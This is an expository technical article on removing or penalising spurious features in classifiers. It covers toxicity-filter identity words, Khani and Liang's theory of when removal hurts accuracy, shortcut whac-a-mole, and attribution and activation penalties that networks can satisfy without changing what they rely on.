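Deleting or penalising a word also changes the weights that training gives to everything else. Greco and colleagues, for example, saw other identity words replace the deleted ones among the strongest signs of toxicity. A model with only two features can be solved exactly. It doesn't describe any real filter, but it illustrates where a penalised word's influence goes and when removing the word makes the classifier worse.

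### Two correlated features

Let x₁ describe the context of a comment, for example how hostile the surrounding words are, and let x₂ describe the listed word. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is r. The raters' labels are toxicity scores that follow

y = a·x₁ + b·x₂

The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the word's weight:

L = E[(y − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂)²] + λ·w₂²

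where E is the average over comments. For any given w₂, the loss is lowest at w₁ = a + r(b − w₂). Substituting this leaves (1 − r²)(b − w₂)² + λw₂², and setting the slope of that expression to zero gives

w₂ = b(1 − r²) / (1 − r² + λ)  and  w₁ = a + r(b − w₂)

At λ = 0 the model reproduces the labels, with w₁ = a and w₂ = b. As λ grows, w₂ shrinks towards zero, and w₁ changes by r for every unit that w₂ loses. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and r = 0.6, reducing the word's weight to zero raises the context's weight from 1 to 1.3. Part of the word's influence moves to the context because the context partly predicts the word. A comment of the kind that usually contains "gay" now gets a higher score than before when the word is absent.

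The factor 1 − r² is the share of the word's variance that the context cannot predict. The penalty halves w₂ when λ equals this factor. The factor is 0.64 here, but it would be about 0.10 if r were 0.95, so the same λ suppresses a word much more when the context can replace it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) uses a matrix version of this factor, the Schur complement, to express how strongly core and spurious features correlate.

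### How much of the word's influence is real

The effect on the target concept depends on why the word influenced the labels. Suppose that a share θ of b reflects what the word really contributes to toxicity and the rest is bias in the labels. The target concept is then a·x₁ + θb·x₂, and the model's squared error on it works out as

error = (1 − r²)(θb − w₂)² + r²(1 − θ)²b²

Without a penalty, w₂ = b and the error is (1 − θ)²b². Full removal sets w₂ = 0, and the error becomes (1 − r²)θ²b² + r²(1 − θ)²b². For any r with r² < 1, full removal gives a lower error only if θ² < (1 − θ)², that is, if θ is below one half. The table gives the errors for a = 1, b = 0.5 and r = 0.6.

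| Real share θ | No penalty | Full removal | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 0.25 | 0.141 | 0.061 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.023 |
| 0.75 | 0.016 | 0.096 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.160 | 0 |

If the word's influence is pure label bias, removing the word cuts the error from 0.25 to 0.09. If the influence is entirely real, removing the word raises the error from 0 to 0.16. Between these extremes, the best penalty reduces the word's weight to θb, which requires λ = (1 − r²)(1 − θ)/θ. An error of r²(1 − θ)²b² remains, because some of the label bias has moved into the context's weight, w₂. Removing this error requires better labels, since the penalty term does not contain w₂ and no value of λ can correct it.

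The training data can't show the developer which row of the table applies, because the raters' labels follow a·x₁ + b·x₂ whatever θ is. Held-out comments with the same kind of labels don't help either. Full removal raises the error against those labels from 0 to 0.16 in every row, including the rows where it brings the model closer to the concept. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) cites a general result that two causal models can produce the same training data but differ in which feature is stable. The developer therefore needs information from outside the data. In this example, careful annotators could relabel a random sample of comments, and the developer could estimate θb by fitting the two weights to the new labels.

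The threshold of one half also assumes that the word and the context are as strongly correlated in use as they were in training. If the correlation in use is r′, full removal helps only when θ is below

(1 − r²) / (2(1 − r·r′))

With r = 0.6 and r′ = 0, the threshold falls to 0.32. The larger weight on the context substituted for the word, but it can't do that once the two occur independently. If the word's influence is entirely real, the error after removal rises from 0.16 to 0.34.

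### Averaging the word out after training

The context takes over part of the word's influence because the developer trains the model with the word suppressed. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) proposes leaving the trained model unchanged. For each input text, an editor program produces versions with different values of the shortcut (a spurious feature a model relies on), and the method combines the model's predictions for these versions. The paper reports that this substantially reduces reliance on shortcuts.

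In the two-feature model, a plain average over the values of x₂ leaves the prediction a·x₁, so no weight shifts to the context. The error on the concept is θ²b². If the word's influence was pure label bias, this error is zero, compared with 0.09 after retraining without the word. If the influence was entirely real, the error is 0.25, compared with 0.16 after retraining. Averaging has the lower error exactly when θ is below one half, so the better choice still depends on θ, which is unknown. Averaging also assumes that the developer knows the shortcut and its possible values, and that the editor changes nothing else.

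### Reducing reliance on length without eliminating it

Automatic marking of spoken English is a real example where the best penalty reduces a feature's influence without removing it completely. Fluent learners tend to say more, so answer length is evidence of proficiency, but it is also easy to exploit. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (Gao, Gales and Knill, 2026) recounts an attempt to trick an essay-marking program in which the most successful entry repeated the same paragraphs 37 times. The program gave it the highest possible score, and a human reader gave it the lowest.

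Gao and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT, a language model for classifying and scoring text, on transcripts of learners' answers. The human scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the number of words, whereas the model's scores had one of 0.87. They then trained the model to minimise

L = −ρ(model's score, human score) + λ · ρ(model's score, word count)

where ρ is a smooth approximation of the rank correlation. At a λ of about 0.13, the model's correlation with word count fell to the human level, and its agreement with the human scores remained competitive. Beyond that point, agreement fell more sharply. A second model, which worked from the audio, behaved similarly when they penalised speaking time. It reached the human level at a λ of about 0.17, at a moderate cost in agreement.

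The human raters provide a reference for how strongly scores should correlate with length, which the two-feature example lacks. However, a score can correlate with a feature it doesn't use. In the two-feature model with θ = 0, the concept is the context alone, yet it still has a 0.6 correlation with the word. A model can therefore match the human correlation without using length as people do. Driving the correlation to zero would be worse, because the model would have to mark learners down for long answers to cancel out everything else that correlates with length.

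### When a redundant feature helps

In the two-feature model, removal did harm only when the word carried real meaning. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removing a feature can do harm even when it adds no information. Earlier work had found that accuracy can fall because the core features are too noisy to predict the label by themselves, or because the removal damages them, which is a particular risk when developers try to erase a property from a network's internal representation. Khani and Liang rule out both causes by assuming that the core features z determine the target y exactly and also determine the spurious feature s, and that removing s leaves z intact.

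The harm comes from having too few examples. When a model has more features than training examples, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. In linear regression, gradient descent ends at the setting with the smallest sum of squared weights. Khani and Liang's simplest case has two core features and one training example:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂  and  s = z₁ + αz₂

The example is z = (1, 0), so s = 1 and y = 2. It contains no information about how z₂ affects y. A model without s fits it with weights (2, 0), whose squares add up to 4. A model with s can fit it with a weight of 1 on z₁ and a weight of 1 on s, whose squares add up to only 2. Gradient descent therefore gives s a weight even though s is redundant.

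Since s = z₁ + αz₂, the model with s predicts 2z₁ + αz₂, and the model without it predicts 2z₁. The correct weight on z₂ is 2, so the first model's weight is off by |α − 2| and the second's by 2. Removing s therefore increases the error for any α between 0 and 4. If α is 2, the model with s has the correct weight on z₂, even though z₂ never varied in training.

In a comment filter, z₂ could be an abusive phrase that is missing from a small training set, and s could be a listed word that usually appears with such phrases. A filter that uses the word will catch some comments containing the new phrase, and it will miss them if the word is removed as a feature. But if the word appears mostly with harmless phrases once the filter is deployed, removing it improves the filter.

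Their main theorem, Proposition 1, gives the exact conditions for any number of features. It separates the directions in which the training inputs vary (seen) from those in which they do not (unseen). Removing s raises the error on a group of test inputs under two conditions. First, the relation between s and the target must have the same sign in the unseen directions as in the seen ones, counting each unseen direction by how much the group varies in it. Second, the weight that training gave to s must be less than twice the best weight for the unseen directions. In the one-example case, the weight is 1 and the best weight is 2/α, so both conditions again hold when α is between 0 and 4.

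Because the conditions depend on the group, removing a feature can help some people and hurt others. Khani and Liang add a third core feature, with y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and again train on a single example in which only z₁ is present. The model with s implicitly gives z₂ a weight of 2, which is correct, and z₃ a weight of −2, which is worse than ignoring it. Removing s sets both weights to zero, which hurts a group that differs mainly in z₂ and helps one that differs mainly in z₃.

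### Why balanced data are not enough

Balancing the data in Dixon and colleagues' experiment left most of the false-positive gap in place. Khani and Liang prove that no condition on how the feature s relates to the label, including balance, can guarantee that removing s will reduce the error.

In their example, y = z₁ + z₃ and s = z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄. In both training examples s is 1, while y is 1 in one and 0 in the other. The feature s therefore doesn't help distinguish the labels. Training still gives it a weight of 1/3, because this allows smaller weights on the other features. In the table below, test set A comes from Khani and Liang, and set B is a further example with the same values of s and y.

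| | z | s | y | Prediction without s | Prediction with s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test set A | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Test set A | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Test set B | (0, −2, 1, −4) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Test set B | (−1, −1, 1, −4) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

On set A, the model without s is more accurate. On set B, the model with s makes no mistakes and the model without s is wrong both times. A developer who looked only at s and y would see the same numbers in training and in both tests. The differences are in the other features, which balancing does not control. The proof shows that such cases exist but does not show that they are common, so balancing can still be a sensible first step.

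By the same arithmetic, removing one spurious feature can make the model rely more on another. Let y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, with two spurious features, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. In the only training example, z₁, s₁ and s₂ all equal 1 and y is 2. The smallest weights that fit are 2/3 on each of these three features. Removing s₂ leaves two features to produce the same total, so the weight on each rises from 2/3 to 1. The model's implicit weight on z₂, which should be 2, falls from −2 to −3, while its weight on z₃, which should also be 2, improves from −2 to 0. The removal therefore makes the model more accurate on inputs that vary in z₃ but less accurate on inputs that vary in z₂.

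### Faces, digits and comments

Khani and Liang tested whether these effects appear outside the linear theory. In their largest test, a small neural network judged from photographs of celebrities whether the person was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was whether the person wore earrings. Only the full model received this feature as a separate input, although earrings could still be visible in the reduced model's photographs. Both models trained on only 1,000 labelled photographs, and the accuracies are averages over 50 runs.

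| | Share of photographs | With the earrings input | Without it | With self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

Removing the feature lowered accuracy by one percentage point overall, but raised it by up to 26 points for people who don't fit the usual pattern of lipstick and earrings, and lowered it by 11 points for people who wear both. Which model is better therefore depends on how common each group is where the model is used.

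In another test, each image showed two handwritten digits side by side, and the task was to name the left one. The spurious feature was the class of the right digit, which matched that of the left digit 90% of the time. Removing this feature lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%, but raised accuracy on mismatched pairs from 53.4% to 64.1%. The gap between the models with and without the feature shrank with more training examples. This supports the explanation, because more examples leave fewer directions unseen.

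The third test trained a logistic regression on word frequencies from 500 labelled Wikipedia comments, each containing at least one of 17 identity terms. Replacing those terms with a single symbol reduced overall accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. Accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic comments that contain "gay" and rose by 19 points on non-toxic ones. Among toxic comments, the largest difference in accuracy between two identity terms fell from 70 points to 28. The classifier became much fairer by that measure, partly because it missed far more of the toxic comments that contain "gay".

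Part of the 40 points may not be a real loss. Khani and Liang found labelling errors in the data, such as a comment that raters had marked as toxic although it said only that a user is gay. A classifier that stops flagging such comments loses measured accuracy but gets closer to the concept. They also found comments that are toxic with one identity term and harmless with another, and lower accuracy on those comments is a real loss. In the two-feature model, θ separates these two components, but the accuracy figures combine them. The test used only 500 training comments, so it probably also exaggerates the loss for a filter with a large training set.

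Removing the spurious feature did protect the models against changes in that feature in all these tests. The full models' accuracy fell to 66.7% on the photographs and 74.9% on the comments when Khani and Liang set the feature to whichever value did the most damage. The reduced models do not use the feature, so their accuracies stayed at 82.5% and 89.0%.

### Self-training

Khani and Liang propose a way to stop using s without losing what it contributed. The developer first trains the full model, with s, on the labelled examples. This model then predicts labels for a large set of unlabelled examples. The developer then trains a second model, which never receives s, on both the original and the predicted labels.

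In the one-example case, the full model's predictions amount to 2z₁ + αz₂. Unlabelled examples in which z₂ varies let the second model learn the weights (2, α). Khani and Liang prove that, with enough unlabelled data, the second model in their linear setting makes the same predictions as the full model. Unlike the full model's, its predictions don't change if someone changes s and leaves z alone.

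The second model therefore does not rely on s, but it inherits the full model's mistakes. If α is 10, the second model gives z₂ a weight of 10 instead of the correct 2, as the full model did. If a filter had learned to treat "gay" as a sign of abuse, self-training could teach the second filter to treat the words that usually surround "gay" the same way. A test that swaps only the identity word would not detect this.

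The method also requires the other features to reveal s, but in the two-feature model they reveal it only partly. A second model that is given only the context and learns from a·x₁ + b·x₂ ends up with the weight a + rb, the same weight as after ordinary removal.

Self-training recovered most of the lost accuracy on the photographs and all of it on the digits. On the comments, it raised accuracy from 89.0% to 89.6%, which Khani and Liang do not consider a large gain. The results on photographs were better than the theory predicts, so the proof does not fully explain why the method worked here. If the second model had copied the full one, its accuracy on people with earrings only would have been about 33%, but it was 58.7%.

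### From one shortcut to another

When Khani and Liang also withheld hair colour from the model that received the earrings input, its accuracy on people with earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. Their theory predicts a fall, but this one was small. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found much larger effects in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They pasted photographs of cars onto backgrounds and added a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, beside each car. The task was to distinguish city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. In training, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time.

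An ordinary network reached 97.6% accuracy on images with the same mix of cars, backgrounds and objects as the training data. Its accuracy was about 15 points lower when the background did not match the car, 11 when the object did not match, and 69 when neither did. Li and colleagues then applied methods that use labels for one of the two shortcuts, the background or the object. One method, which discards training images until each combination of car and object is equally common, eliminated the loss from mismatched objects but increased the loss from mismatched backgrounds from 15.4 to 60.2 points.

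Some of that increase may come from discarding images, which left the network with far fewer examples. But another method, which keeps all the images and gives more weight to the combination with the highest loss, also doubled the loss from mismatched backgrounds. When the methods had labels for both shortcuts, neither loss grew, although overall accuracy fell to between 71% and 92%.

Methods that try to find shortcuts automatically had the same difficulty. Some of them infer which shortcut a network uses from its errors after brief training. After one pass through the data, the network's predictions mostly followed the background, but after two passes they followed the object more. When one such method used the network from the first pass, it therefore reduced the loss from mismatched backgrounds but more than doubled the loss from mismatched objects. With the network from the second pass,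 it did the reverse.

The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and networks learned to associate the watermark with cartons. Adding a watermark to the test images raised a standard network's accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points. The increase was 36 points for a network trained on images with varied textures to reduce its reliance on texture. But the test set has only 50 cartons, so the difference is three photographs. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also warns that removing known shortcuts can lead a model to exploit unknown ones, and that tests usually cover only the known ones.

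### Greater reliance or lost support?

Li and colleagues measured accuracy, and a loss of accuracy does not prove that the network came to rely more on the remaining shortcut. Alavi describes another mechanism, using a linear model in which each feature has a strength and the classifier decides correctly if the features that point to the right answer outweigh those that point to the wrong one. Suppose the core feature has strength 2, the background 3 and a watermark 1.5. If only the background points to the wrong answer, the total is 2 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.5, and the classifier is right. Removing the watermark's influence changes the total to −1, and the classifier is wrong, even though the background's strength has not changed, because it has lost a feature that supported the right answer.

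This differs from Khani and Liang's example, where the weight on the remaining feature grew from 2/3 to 1. The results differ because Alavi's model assumes that the shortcuts are independent of each other among examples with the same label, so none can replace another. When features are correlated even among examples with the same label, or when there are few examples, weight can move between them. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) likewise finds that the effect of a penalty depends on what the shortcut is correlated with.

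Alavi also proves that in his model each further removal leaves accuracy on the worst-affected group the same or better, even when accuracy on other groups falls. In the example, that group is the images where background and watermark are both misleading. Removing the watermark raises their total from −2.5 to −1, and removing the background as well raises it to 2. Li and colleagues' results fit this pattern. In the case where the loss from mismatched backgrounds nearly quadrupled, accuracy on images with both cues mismatched still rose slightly, from 28.8% to 30.7%.

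He tested the theory on photographs of water birds and land birds. The background matched the bird in 95% of the photographs, and a watermark matched it in 90%. To remove a shortcut's influence, he trained the network on edited images in which that shortcut varied at random. The two middle columns give accuracy on images where only one shortcut misleads.

| Shortcuts removed | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Worst group |
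|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | | 85.8% |
| Both | | | 98.2% |

Removing either shortcut lowered accuracy on images where the other one was misleading, but accuracy on the worst group improved each time. The losses can be much larger when there are more shortcuts. In another test, Alavi added eight artificial shortcuts to pictures of cats and dogs and removed four of them. Accuracy fell by 42 points on images where only the remaining four were misleading.

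Removing every shortcut at once avoids these losses. Li and colleagues' method trains a separate final layer for each type of change to the images, such as a new background or a new object, and combines the layers according to which change a test image seems to show. On the car images, it reduced the loss from mismatched backgrounds to 2.1 points, from mismatched objects to 2.7 and from both together to 5.9, while overall accuracy stayed at 96.7%. The method needs no labels for individual images, but someone must first list every type of shortcut.

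The edits must also leave the concept intact. Alavi simulated a faulty editor that pasted a bird of the other class into 5% of the training images but kept the old label. When the developer had removed only the background's influence, these errors reduced accuracy on the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%. On test images with swapped birds, the share that the network classified by the bird fell from 90% to 18%. The wrong labels had made the bird a less reliable predictor of the label in training, while the watermark, which the edits did not change, still predicted it.

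## Can a classifier meet an attribution penalty without changing what it uses?

In the two-feature model, a smaller weight on the word always meant less reliance on it. In a neural network, a smaller attribution doesn't guarantee less reliance, because a word can completely determine the output and still have a tiny attribution.

Let x₂ be 1 if a comment contains the listed word and −1 if it does not, and suppose that a network computes

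f(x₂) = tanh(10·x₂)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The output is almost exactly 1 for comments with the word and −1 for comments without it. Flipping x₂ therefore changes the output by 2, the largest change possible. The input gradient is

f′(x₂) = 10·(1 − tanh²(10·x₂))

The slope is 10 at x₂ = 0, but every comment has x₂ = ±1, where the slope is about 8 × 10⁻⁸. The penalty squares the slope, so even with a λ of a million, it adds less than 10⁻⁸ to the loss for each comment.

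Training can lead a classifier towards meeting the penalty while still using the penalised word. For f = tanh(k·x₂), the slope at the data points is k(1 − tanh²k), which peaks at k ≈ 0.77 and falls as k increases further. If k starts at 1, gradient descent on the penalty alone increases k, so the penalty falls while the classifier relies more on the word. The classification loss also pushes k up if the word predicts the label.

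The result depends largely on which output the developer penalises. Ross and colleagues used the sum of the log-probabilities of all classes. If the network here gives the toxic class a probability of (1 + f)/2, the slope of that sum at x₂ = 1 is about −20, because the log-probability of the rejected class keeps falling steadily as x₂ grows. Their penalty would therefore detect the dependence on x₂, but a penalty on the score itself or on the probability of the predicted class would not.

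### What integrated gradients detect and miss

Integrated gradients also detect the dependence. The path from x₂ = 0 to x₂ = 1 crosses the steep part of the curve, so the attribution is tanh(10) − tanh(0) ≈ 1. At x₂ = −1 it is about −1.

In practice, developers approximate the integral by computing the slope at a limited number of points. Fifty points, the number Liu and Avci used, are enough for tanh(10·x₂). But for tanh(1000·x₂), taking the slope at the midpoints of 50 equal steps gives about 2 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 1, because the whole rise happens before the first point.

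With several features, even the exact integral can miss a dependence, because one feature can receive all the credit for an effect that also depends on another. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂·(2x₁² − 1)

with data at the four points where x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1. At these points the output is simply x₁·x₂, so flipping x₂ always changes it by 2. The integrated gradient of x₂ from a baseline of zero is

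IG₂ = x₂ · ∫₀¹ (2α³x₁³ − αx₁) dα = x₂ · (x₁³ − x₁)/2 = 0

The slope with respect to x₂ changes sign partway along the path, and the contributions from the two parts cancel. Integrated gradients therefore attribute the entire output to x₁ at all four points, so a penalty on x₂'s attribution would be zero. The ordinary input gradient with respect to x₂ is 1 or −1 at these points, so this simpler method detects the dependence on x₂ that integrated gradients miss.

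*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients satisfy both conditions, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over different orders of adding the features. If the possible models are as varied as ordinary neural networks, no rule based on the attributions alone is reliably better than guessing at deciding whether the output is sensitive to a feature near a given input. In particular, an attribution of zero does not imply that the feature has no effect.

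The theorem concerns the worst case among all models that a network could represent, and networks from ordinary training may rarely resemble it. A penalty makes the worst case more relevant, though, because training then favours networks with low attributions regardless of how they achieve them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the output.

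### Guiding a language model with human rationales

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether a language model can meet an attribution penalty without changing what it relies on. They fine-tuned BigBird-RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that can process long texts, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using 6,920 examples. Each sentence came with a human rationale, the words that people judged to justify its label. The penalty was the mean absolute difference between the model's attributions and a target that was greater than zero for words in the rationale and zero for all others.

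This network applies attention in every layer, so the representation at each word's position mixes the representations from the layer below. The classifier predicts from the final representation of a marker at the start of the text.

Ferreira and colleagues guided three attribution methods, in separate networks. Top-layer attention is the set of weights that the marker gives to each position in the last layer. They call it a local method because it describes a single layer. (Earlier, "local" referred to the bare gradient, as opposed to methods with a baseline.) The other two are global, which here means that they take the whole network into account. Input-times-gradient is one of these. The other is attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of all L layers:

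R = Ã_L · … · Ã₂ · Ã₁  with  Ãₗ = ½Aₗ + ½I

Here Aₗ is the attention matrix of layer l, and I is the identity matrix, included because each layer also passes on every position's own representation.

They used other methods only for checking. ALTI measures how much each position contributes to each layer's output and combines these contributions across layers. DecompX splits every representation into the parts that came from each input word and tracks those parts through the network, optionally including the classification head, which computes the final prediction.

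The table shows how well each method's attributions agreed with the rationales on held-out sentences. Agreement is measured by AUC, the probability, in per cent, that a randomly chosen rationale word has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen word outside the rationale. Random attributions would score about 50. The last column is F1 on a separate test set. All figures are averages over 15 random seeds.

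| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | Input-times-gradient | ALTI | DecompX with classification head | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 94.4 |
| Penalty on attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 94.3 |
| Penalty on rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 94.1 |
| Penalty on input-times-gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 94.1 |
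| Constraint on attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 94.5 |
| Constraint on rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 91.1 |
| Constraint on input-times-gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 | 91.6 |

The penalty on top-layer attention raised attention's agreement with the rationales from 35.6 to 78.6. Agreement according to DecompX with the classification head was 58.5 before and 58.4 after, and the scores for rollout and input-times-gradient did not change either. ALTI rose from 59.0 to 64.5, but it includes the attention of the guided layer, so some of that rise may reflect the new weights there. A developer who looked only at attention would conclude that the network had learned to use the words people use, which the other measures mostly do not support.

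### How lower layers kept the old computation

A classifier can meet a penalty on its attention without changing what it uses, because the representation at one word's position can contain information about other words. Suppose a network has learned to treat "Tuesday" as a sign of a bad review. In the sentence "The Tuesday screening was dull", the rationale is "dull". A lower layer can copy information about "Tuesday" to the position of "dull". If the top layer then gives all its attention to that position, its attention agrees perfectly with the rationale, but the prediction can still depend on "Tuesday".

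Attention rollout would detect the copying. In a two-layer example, the position of "dull" attends only to "Tuesday" in the first layer, and the marker and "Tuesday" attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the marker attends only to "dull". The marker's top-layer attention is 1 for "dull" and 0 for "Tuesday", but with the formula above, its rollout scores are ½ for itself and ¼ each for "dull" and "Tuesday". A penalty on rollout would therefore still tend to reduce the network's use of "Tuesday", and it acts directly on the attention in both layers.

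Ferreira and colleagues' measurements fit this account. The penalty on attention changed agreement with the rationales only in the top layer. For every attribution method except top-layer attention, the attributions of ordinary and guided networks for the same sentences were about as similar as those of two ordinary networks with different random seeds.

The penalties on rollout and input-times-gradient failed instead because the networks hardly met them. Agreement for rollout rose only from 27.9 to 28.7. The mean absolute difference was 0.064, compared with 0.032 for a network trained on this penalty alone. Ferreira and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.6 to 1.4 and chose among them by classification loss, which favours networks that don't meet a penalty when doing so would raise that loss.

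Even so, guided networks did somewhat better on reviews from other sources. With the penalty on attention, F1 on a set of long film reviews called Movies rose from 91.0 to 93.1, mainly because fewer runs did badly. The checking methods showed almost no change in how much the networks relied on the rationale words, so the higher F1 does not show that the penalty worked as intended. Agreement with rationales also did not predict which networks would do well on the new reviews, even when Ferreira and colleagues measured it on those reviews.

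### When the network has to meet the penalty

Ferreira and colleagues then made the penalty a constraint. The network had to

minimise L_classification, subject to L_proxy ≤ b

They set the bound b close to the lowest value a network could reach when trained on the penalty alone. The training procedure raises λ for as long as L_proxy is above b.

When the constraint was applied to top-layer attention, attention's agreement with the rationales reached 87.6, close to the 89.0 of a network trained only for that agreement. Test F1 stayed at 94.5. Agreement measured by DecompX with the classification head was 57.6, slightly below the ordinary network's score. The network had almost fully met the penalty, apparently without using the rationale words any more than before.

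The constraint on attention rollout had a real effect, since all the other methods also moved towards the rationales. DecompX with the classification head rose from 58.5 to 76.9. But F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on the test set, and by 1.5 to 2.5 points on each of the four sets of reviews from other sources.

The constraint on input-times-gradient reduced performance more. On Movies, F1 fell from 91.0 to 75.8, with a standard deviation of 15 points between seeds. Only about one run in three met the bound and learned to classify, so Ferreira and colleagues trained extra runs to obtain 15 usable ones. The reported figures leave out the failed runs.

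F1 fell further under this constraint as the texts got longer. The loss was 2.8 points on the test sentences, which average about 25 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 3.9 on Amazon reviews, which average 107. It rose to 5.4 at 168 tokens, 7.9 at 288 and 15.2 on Movies, which averages 786. The sources also differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that what the network learned from short sentences carried over poorly to long reviews. The constraint on rollout shows no such pattern.

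The two kinds of failure call for different remedies. The network with guided attention still relied on the same evidence, so its developer needs a measure that is harder to satisfy in one layer. Guided rollout changed what the network relied on, but classification became worse. A better attribution method would not help in that case, because the problem is the target or the strength of the penalty. A rationale contains enough words to convince a person, but other words in the sentence may still carry useful evidence, and a target of zero discourages the network from using them. The bound was also extreme by design. Ferreira and colleagues also varied λ from 0 to 100, and the classification loss rose as the penalty fell, so a developer might accept a smaller change in what the network uses to keep the classification loss lower.

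Ferreira and colleagues studied one language model on one task, and their checks, ALTI and DecompX, are themselves attribution methods. The checks are reasonable because, on the ordinary network, they were the best of the methods at identifying words whose removal changed the prediction. However, the researchers did not test reliance in the guided networks by changing particular words.

### Spurious signals in the deeper layers of image networks

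Zhang, Williams and Toni (2024), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, measured reliance directly. They used 8,260 knee X-rays with five grades of osteoarthritis. They added a short string of letters to a corner of each image, like the text tags on real X-rays, with a different string for each grade. They then tested the networks on images with strings that matched the grades and on images with random strings. A network that ignores the strings should make about the same errors on both.

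Zhang and colleagues trained one group of networks with a gradient penalty on the area of the string, adapting the penalty from Ross and colleagues. They chose λ using the loss on held-out images with random strings, which gave the penalty a better chance of working than most developers could give it.

The table shows the results for VGG-16, a standard image network. The first two columns of figures come from the extended version of the paper (2023). They show the share of the string's pixels that fell in the quarter of the image with the strongest input gradients, and the share that fell in the quarter with the strongest activations (the outputs of a layer's units) in the deepest layer examined. The errors are in grades, averaged over five runs.

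| Training | String in strongest gradients | String in strongest deep activations | Error, matching strings | Error, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images without strings | 1% | 2% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| No penalty | 66% | 100% | 0.00 | 1.59 |
| Gradient penalty | 2% | 100% | 0.28 | 1.17 |
| Activation penalty | 7% | 6% | 0.40 | 0.59 |

The gradient penalty reduced the strings' share in the strongest gradients from 66% to 2%, close to the level of a network trained without strings. But the penalised network still relied heavily on the strings, since its error was four times as large with random strings as with matching ones. The strings also remained fully visible in its deep activations. The network trained without strings responded to them in its earlier layers too, so visibility alone does not prove reliance, but that response had almost disappeared by the deepest layer.

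The explanation may be the same as in the tanh example. The training images contain only five different strings, so a function can be flat around each string and still give each a different output.

Among the six combinations of network and medical dataset, this is the only clear case in which the network met the gradient penalty but kept using the strings. On children's chest X-rays, where the task was to detect pneumonia, the penalty worked well for VGG-16, whose F1 was 0.94 with matching strings and 0.93 with swapped ones. For DenseNet-121, a deeper network, the strings' share of the strongest gradients was 8% with or without the penalty, and F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.43 when the strings were swapped. This resembles the attention rollout result, where the network also failed to meet the penalty.

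### Penalising the activations

Zhang and colleagues propose a Targeted Activation Penalty, which acts on the activations in several layers:

L_proxy = (1/L) · Σₗ Σᵢⱼ Mₗ(i, j) · Aₗ(i, j)

Aₗ(i, j) is the sum of the activations at position (i, j) in layer l, which are never negative in these networks. Mₗ marks the positions that correspond to the string, and L is the number of layers. The method depends on convolutional networks preserving the layout of the image, so that a string in the corner of the image mainly affects the same corner of each layer.

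They prove that this penalty can also act as a gradient penalty. The units in these networks output zero when their input is negative, and their slope there is also zero. If the penalty switches off every unit that a pixel can influence in a layer, the gradient with respect to that pixel is zero in that layer. The converse does not hold, because a gradient can be zero while the units still respond to the string, as happens in the network with the gradient penalty.

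On the chest X-rays, all three types of network were about as accurate with the activation penalty as networks trained without strings, and swapping the strings made almost no difference. On the knees, random strings raised the errors of DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 by less than 0.03. ResNet-18 also trained faster with the activation penalty, completing about 37 steps per second, compared with 12.5 with the gradient penalty, which requires second derivatives.

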